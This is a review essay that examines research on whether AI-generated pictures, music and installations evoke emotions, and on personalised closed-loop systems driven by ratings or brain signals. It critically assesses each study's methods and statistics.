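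These percentages probably overstate how well the generators evoke the target emotions. An emotion can come first with only four or five of 15 votes, and the list of answers had no "nothing in particular" option, so viewers who felt nothing still had to pick something. Much of the contentment evoked by an image of "a warm blanket draped over a chair beside a glowing fireplace" also comes from the scene the prompt's writer chose rather than from the generator.

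An AI model could replace the 15 raters to some extent for valence. Xing and colleagues found the closest match with EmoProbe, a model they had trained on part of the same ratings. Among the other models, the highest correlations with people's ratings were 0.79 for valence and 0.43 for arousal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people about 75% of the time on which of two pictures was more pleasant and 62% of the time on which was more arousing, compared with 50% for guessing.

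Shu and colleagues report far better agreement for their own judge, 0.82 for valence and 0.78 for arousal, where 1 is perfect. But they checked it on images from their test collections, not on the generator's pictures, which it must score accurately to supply rewards.

### A library of pictures tested on 2,470 people

Psychologists who study emotion need pictures that reliably evoke it, but the standard collections are dated. Some of the photographs are from the 1980s, and an old-fashioned haircut can evoke unintended nostalgia. Most of the photographs also show Western settings. Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, set out to replace these collections with generated pictures and ran the largest human test of such pictures among the studies discussed here.

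The team chose images that had produced strong reactions in earlier research, had ChatGPT describe each one, and gave the descriptions to generators such as Midjourney. They added ideas of their own, repaired hands and faces, and kept the pictures that best fitted the definition of each emotion. People did all the selecting, and the method used no reward model or emotion classifier. The library covers 12 categories, including craving, two kinds of love and a neutral category. The team left out surprise because they doubted that a still picture could produce it.

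In six online studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated 847 generated images. Each image filled the screen for four seconds. Participants then rated how strongly they felt each of the 12 emotions, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), along with valence, arousal and the urge to approach or avoid. They could report feeling nothing, an option the raters in EmoGenie did not have.

The intended emotion received the highest average rating for 544 of the 847 generated images (64%) and for 52 of 96 images from existing databases (54%). This comparison is uneven because many of the 847 were variants of pictures that the team had already picked as promising. The first study made a fairer comparison, in which 589 participants rated database images and generated versions made from descriptions of them. The intended emotion averaged 4.75 for the generated pictures and 4.67 for the originals, a difference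 of 0.03 standard deviations. After allowing for variation between pictures, the plausible range for the difference ran from 0.17 points in favor of the originals to 0.28 points in favor of the generated pictures. The generated pictures therefore scored about as well as the originals, although the matched comparison by Gilbert and colleagues had found somewhat weaker effects for AI-made pictures.

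### The smallest difference people notice

To check whether a difference of 0.07 points on a seven-point scale is trivial, Behnke and colleagues estimated the smallest difference that people notice. After collecting the ratings, they showed participants matched pairs of pictures side by side and asked which had produced more of the emotion, and whether much more or slightly more. For pairs judged slightly different, the earlier ratings of the intended emotion differed by an average of 0.32 points, which served as the estimate. It ranged from 0.08 points for neutral pictures to 0.45 for disgust, or from 0.05 to 0.29 standard deviations.

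The table compares the generated pictures' advantage in the first study with this yardstick.

| Intended emotion | Advantage of AI images (points) | Cohen's d | Smallest noticeable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Awe | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Nurturant love | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Craving | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Attachment love | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
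| Fear | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Sadness | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Anger | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.45 |

Only amusement and awe clearly pass the threshold, and the two kinds of love roughly reach it. The deficits in sadness, anger and disgust are too small for a typical viewer to notice. I would not rely heavily on any single row, since the 96 database images cover 12 categories, about eight each, and one unusually funny picture could shift the result for amusement. The thresholds are also approximate. Pairs that people called equal still differed a little in their ratings, and Behnke and colleagues advise against treating the thresholds as fixed.

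The generated negative pictures were probably weaker because of company policy more than any lack of ability. The generators' safety filters blocked injuries and violence, and early on they also blocked street fights and cruelty to animals. In the sixth study, pictures from newer models with looser filters provoked strong disgust. Those showing adults averaged 5.72, compared with 5.10 for the generated disgust pictures in the first study. The participants and pictures differed between the two studies, so this is only weak evidence that the deficit was temporary.

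Arousal was low throughout. In the first study, generated pictures averaged 2.29 out of 7 and database images 2.17, and the later averages all lay between 2.0 and 2.5. Calm pictures pull the average down, but the same people rated their fear at 4.76 for fear pictures, and fear normally raises arousal. Looking at a still picture for four seconds at home may not arouse people much. Some participants may also have taken "arousing" in its sexual sense, although they had read definitions beforehand.

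### Tailoring pictures to a culture

If pictures provoke emotions better when they resemble the viewer's own world, image generators have a large advantage over photographers because they can easily redraw a scene for each audience. Behnke and colleagues tested this by adapting pictures to African, Asian, Latin American, and European or North American settings, and later to India and the Arabic-speaking countries. Researchers from those regions reviewed the pictures, and the team corrected about a third of them in response.

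Adapting pictures to the viewer's region had a tiny benefit. About 1,000 people rated the intended emotion at 4.70 for pictures adapted to their own region and 4.61 for pictures adapted to another. This gain of 0.09 points (0.05 standard deviations) was statistically reliable but well below the 0.32 points that people notice. Valence, arousal and motivation showed no clear change. The gain was largest for amusement, attachment love and craving, at about 0.10 standard deviations each, and there was no gain for joy.

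Behnke and colleagues suggest that global media have made people familiar with one another's imagery, or that emotional reactions are less cultural than they had expected. The adaptations were also rather superficial. Some reviewers complained of traditional clothes and flowers that looked forced, and of African scenes that focused on poverty. Stereotyped pictures could easily annoy the people they are meant for. Everyone also took part in English, which can dull emotional responses in people with another first language, so the study does not rule out larger gains from more careful tailoring. It tested tailoring only to broad regions, and adjusting pictures to one person's own responses might have a larger effect.

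### Do generators drift towards fear?

A generator might also evoke emotions that nobody requested. Mehta and Buntain suspected that generators lean towards negative emotion whatever the prompt, because they learn from images posted online, where negative content attracts attention. They feared a cycle in which generated negative images spread, attract more attention and end up in the next generator's training data.

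To test for emotional bias, researchers collected prompts from real Stable Diffusion users and the resulting images. They used one classifier to label the emotion in the prompts and another to label the emotion in the images. Excitement was the most common emotion in the prompts, at 43%, while fear made up only 5%. In the images, fear was the most common, at 33%. The researchers then had GPT-4o generate new images from 200 of the prompts, and fear was again the most common, at 38%.

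The gap is large, but nearly all the labels came from models, and the two classifiers are hard to compare. The text classifier could detect several faint emotions in a prompt, whereas the picture classifier could assign only one emotion and had no neutral option. A dragon over a burning city might seem exciting in text but frightening in a picture, even if the generator has no bias. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of the picture labels themselves and accepted 86%, some with doubts, but accepting a suggested label is easier than arriving at it independently. Running the same classifier on human artists' pictures of the same scenes would have been a better control.

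Later evidence from human raters makes a general drift towards fear seem unlikely in the generators tested, at least with short, plain prompts. In the benchmark by Xing and colleagues, prompts for contentment succeeded 88 to 100% of the time. When pictures meant to amuse failed, raters often chose contentment instead, and the weaker generators sometimes produced pictures that conveyed awe or contentment when prompted for fear or sadness. Behnke and colleagues also struggled to generate strong enough negative pictures and faces that were not attractive. The users in Mehta and Buntain's sample may have wanted darker pictures than a classifier inferred from their wording.

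### Feeling an emotion or naming it

All the human results depend on what people say about pictures, and someone can say that a funeral is sad without feeling sad. The studies' designs encouraged this kind of answer. Behnke and colleagues recruited people for a project on eliciting emotion, gave them definitions of the emotions to read, and left a small copy of each picture on the screen while they rated it, which made it easy to guess what each picture was for. The combination of fairly strong fear and low arousal is what one would expect if people were partly labelling the pictures.

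Participants were probably not just naming the emotion each picture was meant to provoke. If they had been, that emotion should have come first for more than 64% of the pictures. Xing and colleagues' raters also mostly chose something other than anger for scenes meant to make them angry. But people can misjudge a picture's purpose, so these mismatches do not prove that the answers matching the intended emotion were sincere.

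The problem affects comparisons as well as averages. In Behnke and colleagues' first study, each generated picture showed much the same scene as the database image it was based on. People who rate the scene, for example by giving sadness a five because a child is crying, will give both pictures the same score even if one moves people more. This would also hide any real benefit of tailoring pictures to a culture. The similar scores of 4.75 and 4.67 are therefore good evidence that generated pictures depict emotional scenes as clearly as standard ones do, but weaker evidence that they move people equally.

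A better test would hide its purpose from participants, show different groups different pictures, and ask about their mood afterwards. The Nightmare Machine's experiment at least used separate groups and general mood questionnaires. Recording sweat or heart rate would also help measure arousal, for which self-reports look least trustworthy. None of these studies measured whether the pictures changed what anyone believed or did.

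## Sadness and awe from generated stories, music and installations

Still pictures shown for four seconds barely aroused the people who rated them. Songs and speeches last several minutes, and some give listeners goosebumps or move them to tears. The group behind the Nightmare Machine first tried to evoke compassion with pictures in Deep Empathy, a project launched with UNICEF in 2017. The group used neural style transfer to show familiar cities as if war had wrecked them, and asked visitors which of two images made them feel more empathy. Later researchers turned to music, poems and live installations, in some cases with much better controls.

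### Awe and chills

Psychologists usually break awe into two parts, as Petrova (2026) explains in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*. One is vastness, the sense that something is larger than oneself or one's ordinary experience. The other is a need for accommodation, the feeling that one's present understanding has to change to fit the experience. Size alone isn't enough, since an enormous car park gives a visitor nothing to rethink.

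Because awe is hard to rate on a scale, some researchers count chills instead. A chill is a shiver or a feeling of cold down the spine, often with goosebumps, at an emotional high point, and most people can say whether they had one. AZoLifeSciences' *Research Reveals Genetic Roots of Aesthetic Chills* (2026) explains that researchers use chills because they are clear, measurable events that connect a private feeling with a bodily response.

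Chills accompany several emotions, not only awe. Bannister (2019), in *Distinct varieties of aesthetic chills in response to multimedia*, asked 179 people about their reactions to music, videos, images and texts, and found three kinds of chills. Warm chills came with smiling and relaxation, cold chills with frowning, sadness and anger, and moving chills with tears and a lump in the throat. *Vigilance and Social Chills with Music* links one type of musical chill to awe and another to empathy and being moved. A chill is therefore a sign of a strong reaction, but it doesn't identify the emotion. *Aesthetic chills cause an emotional drift in valence and arousal* describes even the effect of chills on valence and arousal as unclear, although brain studies connect chills with reward.

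### Predicting who gets chills

Schoeller, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting individual differences in peak emotional response*, tried to predict whom a clip would move. They gave 2,937 people in Southern California questionnaires about their personality, mood and background, then played each person one of 40 clips, made up of 20 recordings in both video and audio-only versions. The team had found many of the recordings by searching YouTube and Reddit comments for words such as "goosebumps" and "frisson". Afterwards, 1,508 people (51.3%) reported chills.

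A classifier then predicted each answer from facts about the person, which did not include the clip they had received. The team trained it on three quarters of the participants and tested it on the rest, over 10,000 random splits. The team balanced the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. The best version scored 73.5% using five facts: age, sex, how aroused the person felt beforehand, how readily they become absorbed in experiences, and how readily they feel moved.

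That version was the best of 2,054 combinations, and the classifier with all 15 original facts scored 68.2%. Choosing the best version on the same data inflates its score, but probably not by much here, because dropping a single questionnaire about positive emotions raised accuracy to 72.1% and the four runners-up scored between 73.2 and 73.4%. A separate model predicted the intensity of the chills less well. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, so they accounted for about 23% of the variation in intensity, not the 48% given in the paper's abstract.

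Whether someone got chills depended much less on the clip than on the person. *ChillsDB 2.0* (Schoeller, Christov Moore and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ten most effective clips gave chills to between 56.6% and 75.7% of recipients, with a choir's "Hallelujah" at the top. The odds ratios in the 2024 paper imply about 34% for the least effective. Some of this spread is due to chance, since only about 73 people received each clip.

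The team also fitted models that gave each clip its own baseline, and these allow a rough estimate of the clip's share. On the log-odds scale that such models use, the baselines had a variance of about 0.06. The variation among people who received the same clip has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on that scale. The clip's share is then

0.06 / (0.06 + 3.29) ≈ 2%.

It rises to about 3% in the model that also included people's traits. A forecaster who knew only the clip would be right roughly 55% of the time.

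This estimate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the clips. They wanted recordings that give people chills, so the 40 differ much less than recordings in general do. If they had chosen recordings at random, including weather reports, the clip would matter far more. The experiment suggests that replacing one clip known to be powerful with another makes little difference on average.

Familiarity had a larger effect. Of the 410 people who already knew their clip, 77% had chills, compared with 47% of the others. People may return to recordings that move them, or their memories may add to the effect. Listeners have no such history with a newly generated clip.

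Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the way people fill in forms. A person who readily agrees with statements about being absorbed and moved may also readily agree that a clip gave them chills. The team identified one group, mostly men with graduate degrees, in which 88% reported chills and average scores for absorption, extraversion and positive emotion were higher than in the sample as a whole. Openness to experience, which the team had expected to predict chills, was almost identical in people with and without them. Nobody recorded goosebumps directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern reflects real sensitivity. The reports did fit with one another, though. In the same sample, *Self-transcendence accompanies aesthetic chills* found that people who reported chills also reported more self-transcendence, a feeling of connection to something beyond oneself.

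Schoeller's team hopes eventually to give each patient with depression the right clip at the right time. The classifier identifies people who are prone to chills, but it can't yet choose between clips for a particular person. To test matching, researchers would have to give some people a clip picked for them and others a clip picked at random.

Schoeller told PsyPost, in *Unlocking the psychological mystery of aesthetic chills*, that the team was using language models and speech synthesis to make "clones" of chill-inducing clips, aimed at beliefs common in depression such as shame and mistrust. All 40 clips in the 2024 study were existing YouTube recordings, so its results do not show whether the clones work.

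### A mirror designed to evoke awe

Peters, Bujic and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Catalyst for Transformative Experiences*, built an installation to evoke awe. It was a digital mirror in which a generative model transformed viewers' reflections in real time. They designed four scenarios, each based on a strategy for producing awe, and tested the mirror on 40 people in two experiments, one in Riga and one in Tampere, Finland. Participants filled in established questionnaires about their emotions, and a headset recorded their brain activity.

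Peters and colleagues concluded that the mirror can induce awe, and that people with certain personality traits reported more of it. Forty people is a small sample for the personality finding. If the measured correlation were 0.4, for example, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

The team's conference abstract reports no test against an ordinary mirror or an artist's animation, so viewers may have felt awe because a machine transformed their faces before their eyes, whatever it drew. The awe may also owe more to the designers, who chose the effect in advance, than to the model that produced it, as with the Nightmare Machine's zombie picture.

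### Generated music compared with human music

*A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* (Qi, Song and Yu, 2026) compared 16 pieces by human composers with 16 by Suno, a commercial music generator. Each piece was meant to convey rage, ecstasy, terror or grief. The team analysed answers from 283 students without musical training, who used a list to pick the emotion they heard.

The students recognized rage 25.4 percentage points more often in the human music. The gap was 21.5 points for ecstasy and 17.0 for terror, but only 4.2 for grief, which could be chance. The effect sizes, measured by Cramér's V (where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), were 0.27 for rage, 0.21 for ecstasy, 0.17 for terror and 0.07 for grief. Qi and colleagues had expected a smaller gap for low-arousal emotions, because sad music relies on steadier patterns, whereas rage needs abrupt changes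 in rhythm and loudness. But with so few pieces per emotion, a couple of poorly chosen pieces on either side could have shifted the results.

Suno's sad music was thus about as recognizable as the composers', but the students did not report whether it made them sad.

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners' responses to music made by AI or attributed to it. In one study, 101 people heard Japanese pop songs and had trouble telling which were AI-generated, yet judged the human songs more emotionally intense. In another, 22 people rated clips from three generators, and the emotion they recognized was associated with the one they felt. The generators conveyed "energetic" more accurately than "sluggish" or "peaceful". This is compatible with the results for Suno, because a generator can handle energetic music better than other kinds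 and still trail human composers most on it.

In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people videos set to human-composed music and two kinds of AI-generated music. Viewers' pupils widened more with the AI music, and some AI versions also raised reported arousal. How pleasant viewers felt did not differ significantly. But pupils also widen with novelty and mental effort, and viewers found the human music more familiar. The study is decent evidence that generated music can stir people, but not that it stirs them more than human-composed music does.

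### When people believe that an AI made the work

Studies that compare different works can't separate the effect of a work's quality from the effect of people's beliefs about its maker. To isolate the effect of those beliefs, researchers show everyone the same work and change only whom they name as its maker.

*Defending humankind*, by Millet, Buehler and colleagues, reported four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants found the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when its label credited an AI. *Less Awe-some Art*, by White and Ponce de Leon, extended the finding to empathy in five preregistered studies with 1,598 people.

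In the first of the five studies Petrova describes, visitors to two art museums looked at AI-generated paintings of people in hardship, such as miners and survivors of natural disasters. The researchers told half of the visitors that a human artist named Jamie Kendricks had made the paintings. Those visitors felt more empathy for the people depicted than visitors who knew an AI had made them, which gives anyone who wants to move an audience a reason to hide that a work is AI-generated. The second study used paintings by real artists, and viewers again felt less empathy when the label named an AI.

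In the third study, readers felt less awe at poems about love, nature or family when they believed a computer program had written them. The study changed only the stated author, so it does not show whether a model's poems or sad stories move readers as much as a good writer's do.

The fourth study also measured behaviour. Passers-by in the lobby of an office building looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then donate part of their payment to charity. Those who believed an AI had made the painting were less likely to give anything.

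In the last study, the AI label reduced both parts of awe. People found a painting of tsunami survivors less vast and felt less need to rethink anything. In Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*, White suggests that people search less for meaning in a work when they think an AI made it. White and Ponce de Leon argue that the loss of awe then reduces empathy. This is plausible, but the experiments varied only the label, so general disappointment with AI art might have lowered awe and empathy separately. Ruling that out would require changing people's awe by some other means.

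The evidence for music is more mixed. The table shows what happened when researchers attributed the same music to an AI rather than a person. The first five rows come from He and Sun's review, and the last comes from a later experiment, *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026).

| Music | Listeners | Effect of the AI label on feelings | Effect on liking or perceived quality |
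|---|---|---|---|
| Classical piano performances | 120 | Less pleasant; little or no change in arousal | Lower |
| Electronic and classical excerpts | 136 to 399 in each of five experiments | Less consistent than for liking and quality | Lower for classical, weak or absent for some electronic |
| The same music with two origin stories | 50 and 372 | Less intense | Lower |
| One purely musical work | about 250 | No significant difference | Lower |
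| AI-generated pop songs | 64 | More positive emotion | Mostly no difference |
| Pop songs with Norwegian lyrics | 400 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

He and Sun conclude that the label affects considered judgments, such as liking and quality, more consistently than immediate feelings. Genre seems to matter too, perhaps because listeners already associate electronic music with machines and classical music with human skill.

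Fleckenstein and colleagues ran one of the more careful of these experiments, and the largest that found no effect. They played three unfamiliar songs in Norwegian to people in Britain and the United States who did not understand the language, so the lyrics could not influence them. Human musicians had written and recorded the songs, and software had altered the voices. Half the listeners read that a human musician had made the songs, and the other half read that an AI model had.

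Listeners who read a neutral description of a human musician rated how moved they felt at about 55 out of 100. The AI label lowered this by 4.3 points, or roughly 0.14 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 10.4 points lower to 1.8 points higher. Feelings such as wonder and tenderness fell by 3.5 points and sadness and tension by 0.6, but both changes could be chance. These results make a large label effect unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected. Listeners did feel less moved, by 6.6 points, when they read that the human musician had abused aspiring artists, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

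The contrast with the paintings and poems may depend on how much meaning people look for. A painting of disaster survivors can make viewers wonder what the artist wanted to convey, whereas a song in an unknown language gives listeners less to interpret. An experiment by Wu and Holmes, included in He and Sun's review, fits this explanation. Wu and Holmes played 300 listeners instrumental music composed by a person or a program, and varied who they said had composed it. When told that the composer was an AI, listeners imagined fewer stories during the music and became less involved in them, whether or not this was true.

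## Images adjusted to one person's ratings or brain signals

Behnke and colleagues adapted pictures to the viewer's region of the world and gained only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. A closed loop, in which each response decides the next picture, could adapt to a single viewer. It might find pictures that move that person but not most others. But it has to learn from very little data, because nobody can rate thousands of pictures in one sitting. Each rating or brain recording is also noisy.

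### How MindPilot searches

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop of this kind for images. When a program scores the images, engineers can often calculate how any small change to an image would alter the score. A person provides only the score, so MindPilot fits a simple stand-in model, called a surrogate, to the scores collected so far and uses it to estimate which changes should improve the score.

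1. The system shows a batch of pictures, at first drawn at random from a pool.
2. Each picture gets a score. This can be the person's own rating, or the similarity between a target pattern and the person's brain signals, recorded by electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).
3. The system updates its stored scores for the best pictures and for others that resemble them, so that promising kinds of picture become more likely to appear.
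4. The surrogate learns to predict the score of any picture from its CLIP encoding.
5. The system moves an encoding a small step in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and a diffusion model draws the result.
6. The next batch combines blends of two high-scoring pictures, unused pictures from the pool, and the two high-scoring pictures themselves.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, whose prediction for a picture with encoding z is

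f(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here y lists the scores so far, k(z) lists the new picture's similarity to each scored picture, K holds the similarities among the scored pictures, I is the identity matrix, and λ allows for noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of earlier scores in which the pictures most similar to the new one count most and near-duplicates do not count twice.

When the target was a pattern of brain signals, Li and colleagues compared the loop with random guidance. After ten rounds, EEG-guided images scored 0.71 for resemblance to the target picture, against 0.57 for randomly guided ones. The match between the brain signals improved much less, from 0.524 to 0.546.

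### MindPilot's emotion test

The emotion test used ratings instead of brain signals. Ten people saw each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The pictures came either from a pool of 127, mostly taken from standard collections of emotional images, or from the generator. The system tried to raise the ratings, and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps.

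The rise is hard to interpret because some increase is almost guaranteed, and Li and colleagues report no control condition for this test. Suppose the ratings of ten pictures are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.17. The four highest-rated pictures will average about 0.60. A system could match the reported gain by showing those four again without generating any new ones, as long as people rated them the same way the second time. MindPilot's general procedure does carry its best pictures forward.

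A comparison with random guidance would have shown how much of the rise came from the loop. A comparison with a fixed series of the pool's most pleasant pictures would have shown whether the loop improved on that simpler method. The team could easily have assembled such a series, since most of the pool came with ratings from earlier studies. Its ratings might well have started above 0.60, which is only slightly more pleasant than neutral. Participants also knew the study's purpose, so some may have raised their ratings to be helpful.

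### Evolving frightening animals

*Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024), an earlier study, included the missing control. The team showed 20 people generated pictures and asked them to rate their fear on a ten-point scale. After every eight pictures, an evolutionary algorithm recombined the encodings of those with the best scores to produce eight more, for ten generations. At first the algorithm could vary all 768 numbers in an encoding, and the pictures never converged. The method worked once the team restricted the search to 80 dimensions that described differences among 2,700 animal pictures.

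The algorithm ran under three conditions, scoring pictures by the person's fear ratings, by their skin conductance (which rises with sweating), or with random numbers as a control. Over the last three generations, pictures evolved using fear ratings were rated 1.67 points more frightening than the control pictures. The generator and the question were the same in every condition, so this is decent evidence that the feedback made the pictures more frightening.

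Pictures guided by skin conductance frightened people no more than the control pictures did. They still mostly turned into insects, as the pictures guided by fear ratings did, whereas the control pictures tended towards mammals. Valevicius and colleagues suggest that the body's reaction did not match conscious fear, and that these insects lacked whatever makes an insect scary. A simpler possibility is that one sweat response per picture is too noisy to guide the images beyond choosing a broad category. The team asked only about fear, and insects disgust many people, so the ratings may include some disgust.

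### Images built from a model of the brain

Running a loop through a brain scanner is slow and expensive. Neuroscientists more often record a large set of responses once, train a model to predict them, and then search for images with the model alone. The recordings usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. An existing image-recognition network turns each image x into a list of features φ(x), and the model learns weights w so that

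predicted activity = w · φ(x).

A generator then searches for the image with the highest predicted activity in a chosen part of the brain. The prediction only stands in for a measured response, so researchers have to scan people again to see whether the two match.

In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023), Gu, Jamison and colleagues generated images to maximize predicted activity in visual areas that respond to faces, bodies and words. They made the predictions by averaging models trained on the brain responses of eight people, who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. In six new people, the generated images produced more activity in the targeted areas than images with average predicted activity. The team also used the averaged model to pick the photographs with the highest predicted activity from a set of 72,000. These photographs worked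 as well as the generated images for the face and body areas and better for the word area, probably because the generator could not draw legible text.

### The amygdala and felt fear

The amygdala, a small cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, is the brain region most often linked to fear. In *Disentangling Human Amygdala Activity with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2024) used scans of people watching films to train models that predict its activity. The predictions were better than chance, but their average correlation with the measured activity was apparently only about 0.05. Jang and Kragel then synthesized images to maximize the predicted activity and tested them only in the models. A classifier could usually identify which region an image was meant for from the predicted responses, but this doesn't show that the images would affect a real amygdala.

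In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) took 65 photographs with near-zero predicted amygdala activity and altered each one to raise the prediction. Six new people then viewed the results in a scanner. The altered images produced more amygdala activity than the originals, but no more than the 65 photographs with the highest predicted activity. Images altered to lower the activity had no clear effect.

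The successful images were mostly faces with strong expressions, and many were smiling, which would be unexpected if the method produced fear. The experiment measured brain responses but did not establish what the six people felt. The amygdala responds to several things, including threat, pleasantness and whatever stands out as important, so raised activity is weak evidence of fear in particular. Facial expressions are similarly unspecific as evidence of emotion.

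Researchers also dispute whether the amygdala produces the feeling of fear. Valevicius and colleagues argue that it may instead coordinate the body's reactions to danger, such as sweating and getting ready to move, while the conscious feeling depends on other regions. They propose evolving images to maximize fear-related activity in different regions and then asking people how frightened they are. If images tuned to one region frighten people and images tuned to another do not, that would be evidence that the feeling depends on the first region.

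### Feedback that left arousal unchanged

A loop can also measure a person's state and report it back so that they can regulate it themselves. In a 2019 experiment by Faller and colleagues, 16 people flew a simulated aircraft through rings that gradually shrank. On some flights they heard a heartbeat whose loudness followed their arousal, as estimated from EEG. On others they heard a sham version or nothing. On the hard course, they lasted about seven seconds longer with real feedback than in silence.

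*Multimodal Physiological Decoding Reveals Individualized Arousal Dynamics in Closed-Loop Neurofeedback* (Natarajan and Sajda, 2026) reanalyzed the recordings using a new estimate of arousal based on heart rate, breathing, sweating and pupil size. Average arousal followed the same course over a flight whether the feedback was real, sham or absent. Mean arousal, peak arousal and the area under the arousal curve did not differ significantly between these conditions. So the feedback improved performance without any detectable lasting change in arousal.

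Natarajan and Sajda think the feedback helped pilots calm themselves at critical moments, such as the approach to a small ring. That is possible, but they had too little data to test it. Their result also doesn't rule out a small overall shift, and the sham signal was half real, so the comparison with silence is more informative. They trained the new estimate to distinguish flying through large rings from flying through smaller ones, so it may mainly track the difficulty of the task. If so, it would follow the same course under any feedback. It correlated at 0.71 with heart rate, but heart rate also rises when a task gets harder. The original experiment had found signs of lower arousal with real feedback, including smaller pupils, so it is still unclear whether the feedback calmed pilots.

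This experiment is relevant to the image loops because it shows that a system can continuously measure and respond to people's arousal and change their behavior, with little sign that it has changed their arousal. The experiment did not generate or select any stimuli.

### Playlists guided by brain signals

*A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop that selects existing songs. Each participant first heard three songs that had given them chills before and three that another participant had chosen, while earphones recorded EEG from inside the ears. The team trained one model to predict the person's pleasure from the sound of a song, and a second to tell from the EEG whether the person was hearing their own songs or the other participant's. They treated the second model's output as a measure of pleasure.

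The second model was right 73.6% of the time on held-out data, but this probably overstates its accuracy. The team cut each recording into four-second windows that overlapped by half and randomly assigned them to training or testing, so many test windows shared part of their signal with training windows. People also know their own favourite songs, so the model may partly detect familiarity.

The system then chose from 7,225 Japanese chart songs to make four playlists per person, two meant to increase pleasure and two meant to reduce it. For only one playlist in each pair, the system used the EEG after every song to update its choices. The table shows the averages for the 20 people in the final analysis.

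| Playlist | Chills over six songs | Pleasure (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to increase pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69.5 |
| Meant to increase pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60.1 |
| Meant to reduce pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51.1 |
| Meant to reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49.2 |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in the use of brain signals. The row with EEG shows one more chill and 9.4 more points of pleasure, but either difference could be due to chance. The plausible range for the difference in pleasure runs from 3.6 points lower with EEG to 22.5 points higher. If the true gain is about nine points, an experiment would need roughly 70 listeners to have a good chance of detecting it.

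The EEG-guided playlist's clear gains were over the playlists designed to be less enjoyable, which should be easy to beat. The pleasure that the model inferred from EEG also rose reliably compared with the same playlist without EEG. But the system chose songs to increase that score, so the rise is weak evidence that listeners enjoyed the music more. All of the researchers work for VIE, which makes the earphones.

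### What one person's data add

A simple model helps to show when adapting to one person should pay off. Write person i's measured response to stimulus j as

response = aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + e,

where aᵢ is how strongly the person responds to everything, bⱼ is how well the stimulus works on people in general, cᵢⱼ is the person's particular taste for it, and e is measurement noise. A system can't change aᵢ by choosing a different stimulus. This limits the use of predicting chills from personal traits, as Schoeller's team did. A stimulus chosen for the average person makes use of b, and personal feedback can make use of b and c together.

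If b and c each have a variance of 1 and measurement is perfect, the expected gain from the best stimulus for the individual is √2 times that from the best one for the average person, or about 41% larger. If the system instead chooses from a single reading per stimulus, with a noise variance of 2, the expected gain shrinks by the same factor. The personal choice is then no better than the average one, and with more noise it is worse. A surrogate that pools data from similar pictures can reduce the noise, but only if people respond similarly to the pictures it groups together.

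Gu and colleagues made the most direct comparison using generated images, measuring brain activity. In a second session, they built a personal model for each of their six participants and generated images to maximize activity in that person's main face area. They compared these with images made for the average person and images made for the other five participants. The table shows the personal images' advantage on a normalized scale of brain activity, with asterisks marking differences that were statistically significant after correction.

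| Face region, from earlier to later in visual processing | Over average-person images | Over other people's images |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fusiform face area 1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Fusiform face area 2 | 0.08 | 0.11* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.21* | 0.18* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | 0.13* |

Personalization made no clear difference in the target brain region but helped somewhat in later regions. Selecting natural photographs with a personal model didn't help in any region. Each personal model had only about 2% as much data as the models used for the average, so longer recordings might produce a larger gain.

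In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) generated images from the averaged predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The images significantly raised activity in three of the five targeted visual regions, and the responses were similar in size to those in the team's earlier test. People's visual areas seem to be alike enough that a model built from other people's data works fairly well, though emotional tastes may vary more.

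Music gives some reason to think so. In the first session of Kondoh and colleagues' experiment, people had an average of 20.7 chills with songs they had chosen themselves and 6.7 with songs another participant had chosen for the same purpose. Pleasure was 86 out of 100 for their own choices and 57 for the others. This is by far the largest personal effect in these experiments, and the researchers got it by asking people what they liked. Much of it must come from memories and familiarity.

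The missing experiment for generated images is fairly simple. Researchers could show each participant the final images from their own loop, the final images from other people's loops, and images that scored well with people in general, without saying which were which. If participants' own images provoked no stronger emotions than the others, the loop would have produced images that frighten or please nearly everyone, and a shared library would work as well without measuring each viewer.

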